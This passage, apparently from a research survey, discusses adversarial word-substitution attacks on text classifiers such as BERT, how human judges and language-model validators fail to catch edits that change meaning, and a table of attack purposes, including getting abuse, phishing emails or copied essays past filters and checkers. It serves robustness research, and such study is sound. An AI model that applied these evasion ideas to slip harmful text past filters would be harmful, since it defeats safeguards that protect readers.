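Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words of a text. Rare words raise it even when they are correct. Suppose the original is "The soup was lukewarm", and the model gives "tepid" a probability of 0.0001 after "The soup was" and "delicious" a probability of 0.05. The other three words are the same, so the perplexity with "tepid" is (0.05/0.0001)^(1/4), or about 4.7, times as high as with "delicious". A filter based on perplexity would therefore favour "delicious", which reverses the meaning of the review. Classifiers trained to recognise acceptable sentences aren't a safe alternative, since *Elephant in the Room* reports that one based on BERT accepted word salad.

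These failures can make bad attacks look good. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) attacked misinformation classifiers, and human judges found that only 11% of its texts kept their meaning. One text changed "a professional athlete" to "a professional maid". In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), judges found that 7% of the texts kept their meaning and labelled 63% "changed meaning" and 30% "nonsensical", although the attack had scored well on automatic measures.

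Current language models are better judges, but they still miss subtle changes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a test with known errors planted in edited reviews. One model, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 58% to 68% of the edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. Requiring a second model to agree cut this to at most 18%, but the pair also rejected half of the edits that human labels marked as correct. A model can come close to people when it only has to label the text. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the original label to 60.6% of the MR texts produced by the 2020 hard-label genetic attack and 66.2% of those produced by LBA, about two and four points below their volunteers' figures.

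A model that labels texts more accurately than people do can also be a poor substitute for them. The texts that matter most for an attack are those where people disagree with the intended label, and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points out that such a model, used as a validator, won't reveal them.

### What each purpose requires

Not every use of these attacks needs natural text. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) object that researchers mix up several purposes, including security, evaluation and data augmentation, and they call for security research that starts from what real attackers want. Someone posting abuse needs readers to understand it, but may not care whether they notice odd spelling. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case, in which people who download an illegally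 shared document know that someone has altered it and don't mind.

| Purpose | Label kept | Meaning kept | Grammar intact | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a classifier's faults | yes | no | no | no |
| Getting abuse past a filter | yes | the abusive part | no | no |
| Getting a phishing email past a filter | yes | the request | mostly | yes |
| Getting a copied essay past a plagiarism checker | yes | yes | yes | yes |
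| Showing that a model misreads ordinary English | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Training data also needs correct labels, but natural text may help in training too. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to the MR training set, BERT's accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly. Examples from the strict version of TextFooler raised it slightly, although there were far fewer of them. Neither set made the model significantly more robust.

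Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that text which readers misread or distrust is no real threat to a system that people check. This is right for phishing and fake news, which have to deceive readers, but a robustness test doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. Real reviews also contain clumsy sentences, and if people still call a clumsy review negative while the classifier calls it positive, the classifier is wrong.

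Hauser and colleagues respond that such attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor data. They trained BERT on random word substitutions and combined its outputs for eight randomly altered copies of each text. TextFooler's success rate on AG News fell from 85.0% to 3.9%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by only 0.7 points. The original model could still be at fault even though a simple defence removes most of the errors. But the result suggests that the fault lay in handling unfamiliar wording, which is a narrower problem than failing to understand ordinary synonyms.
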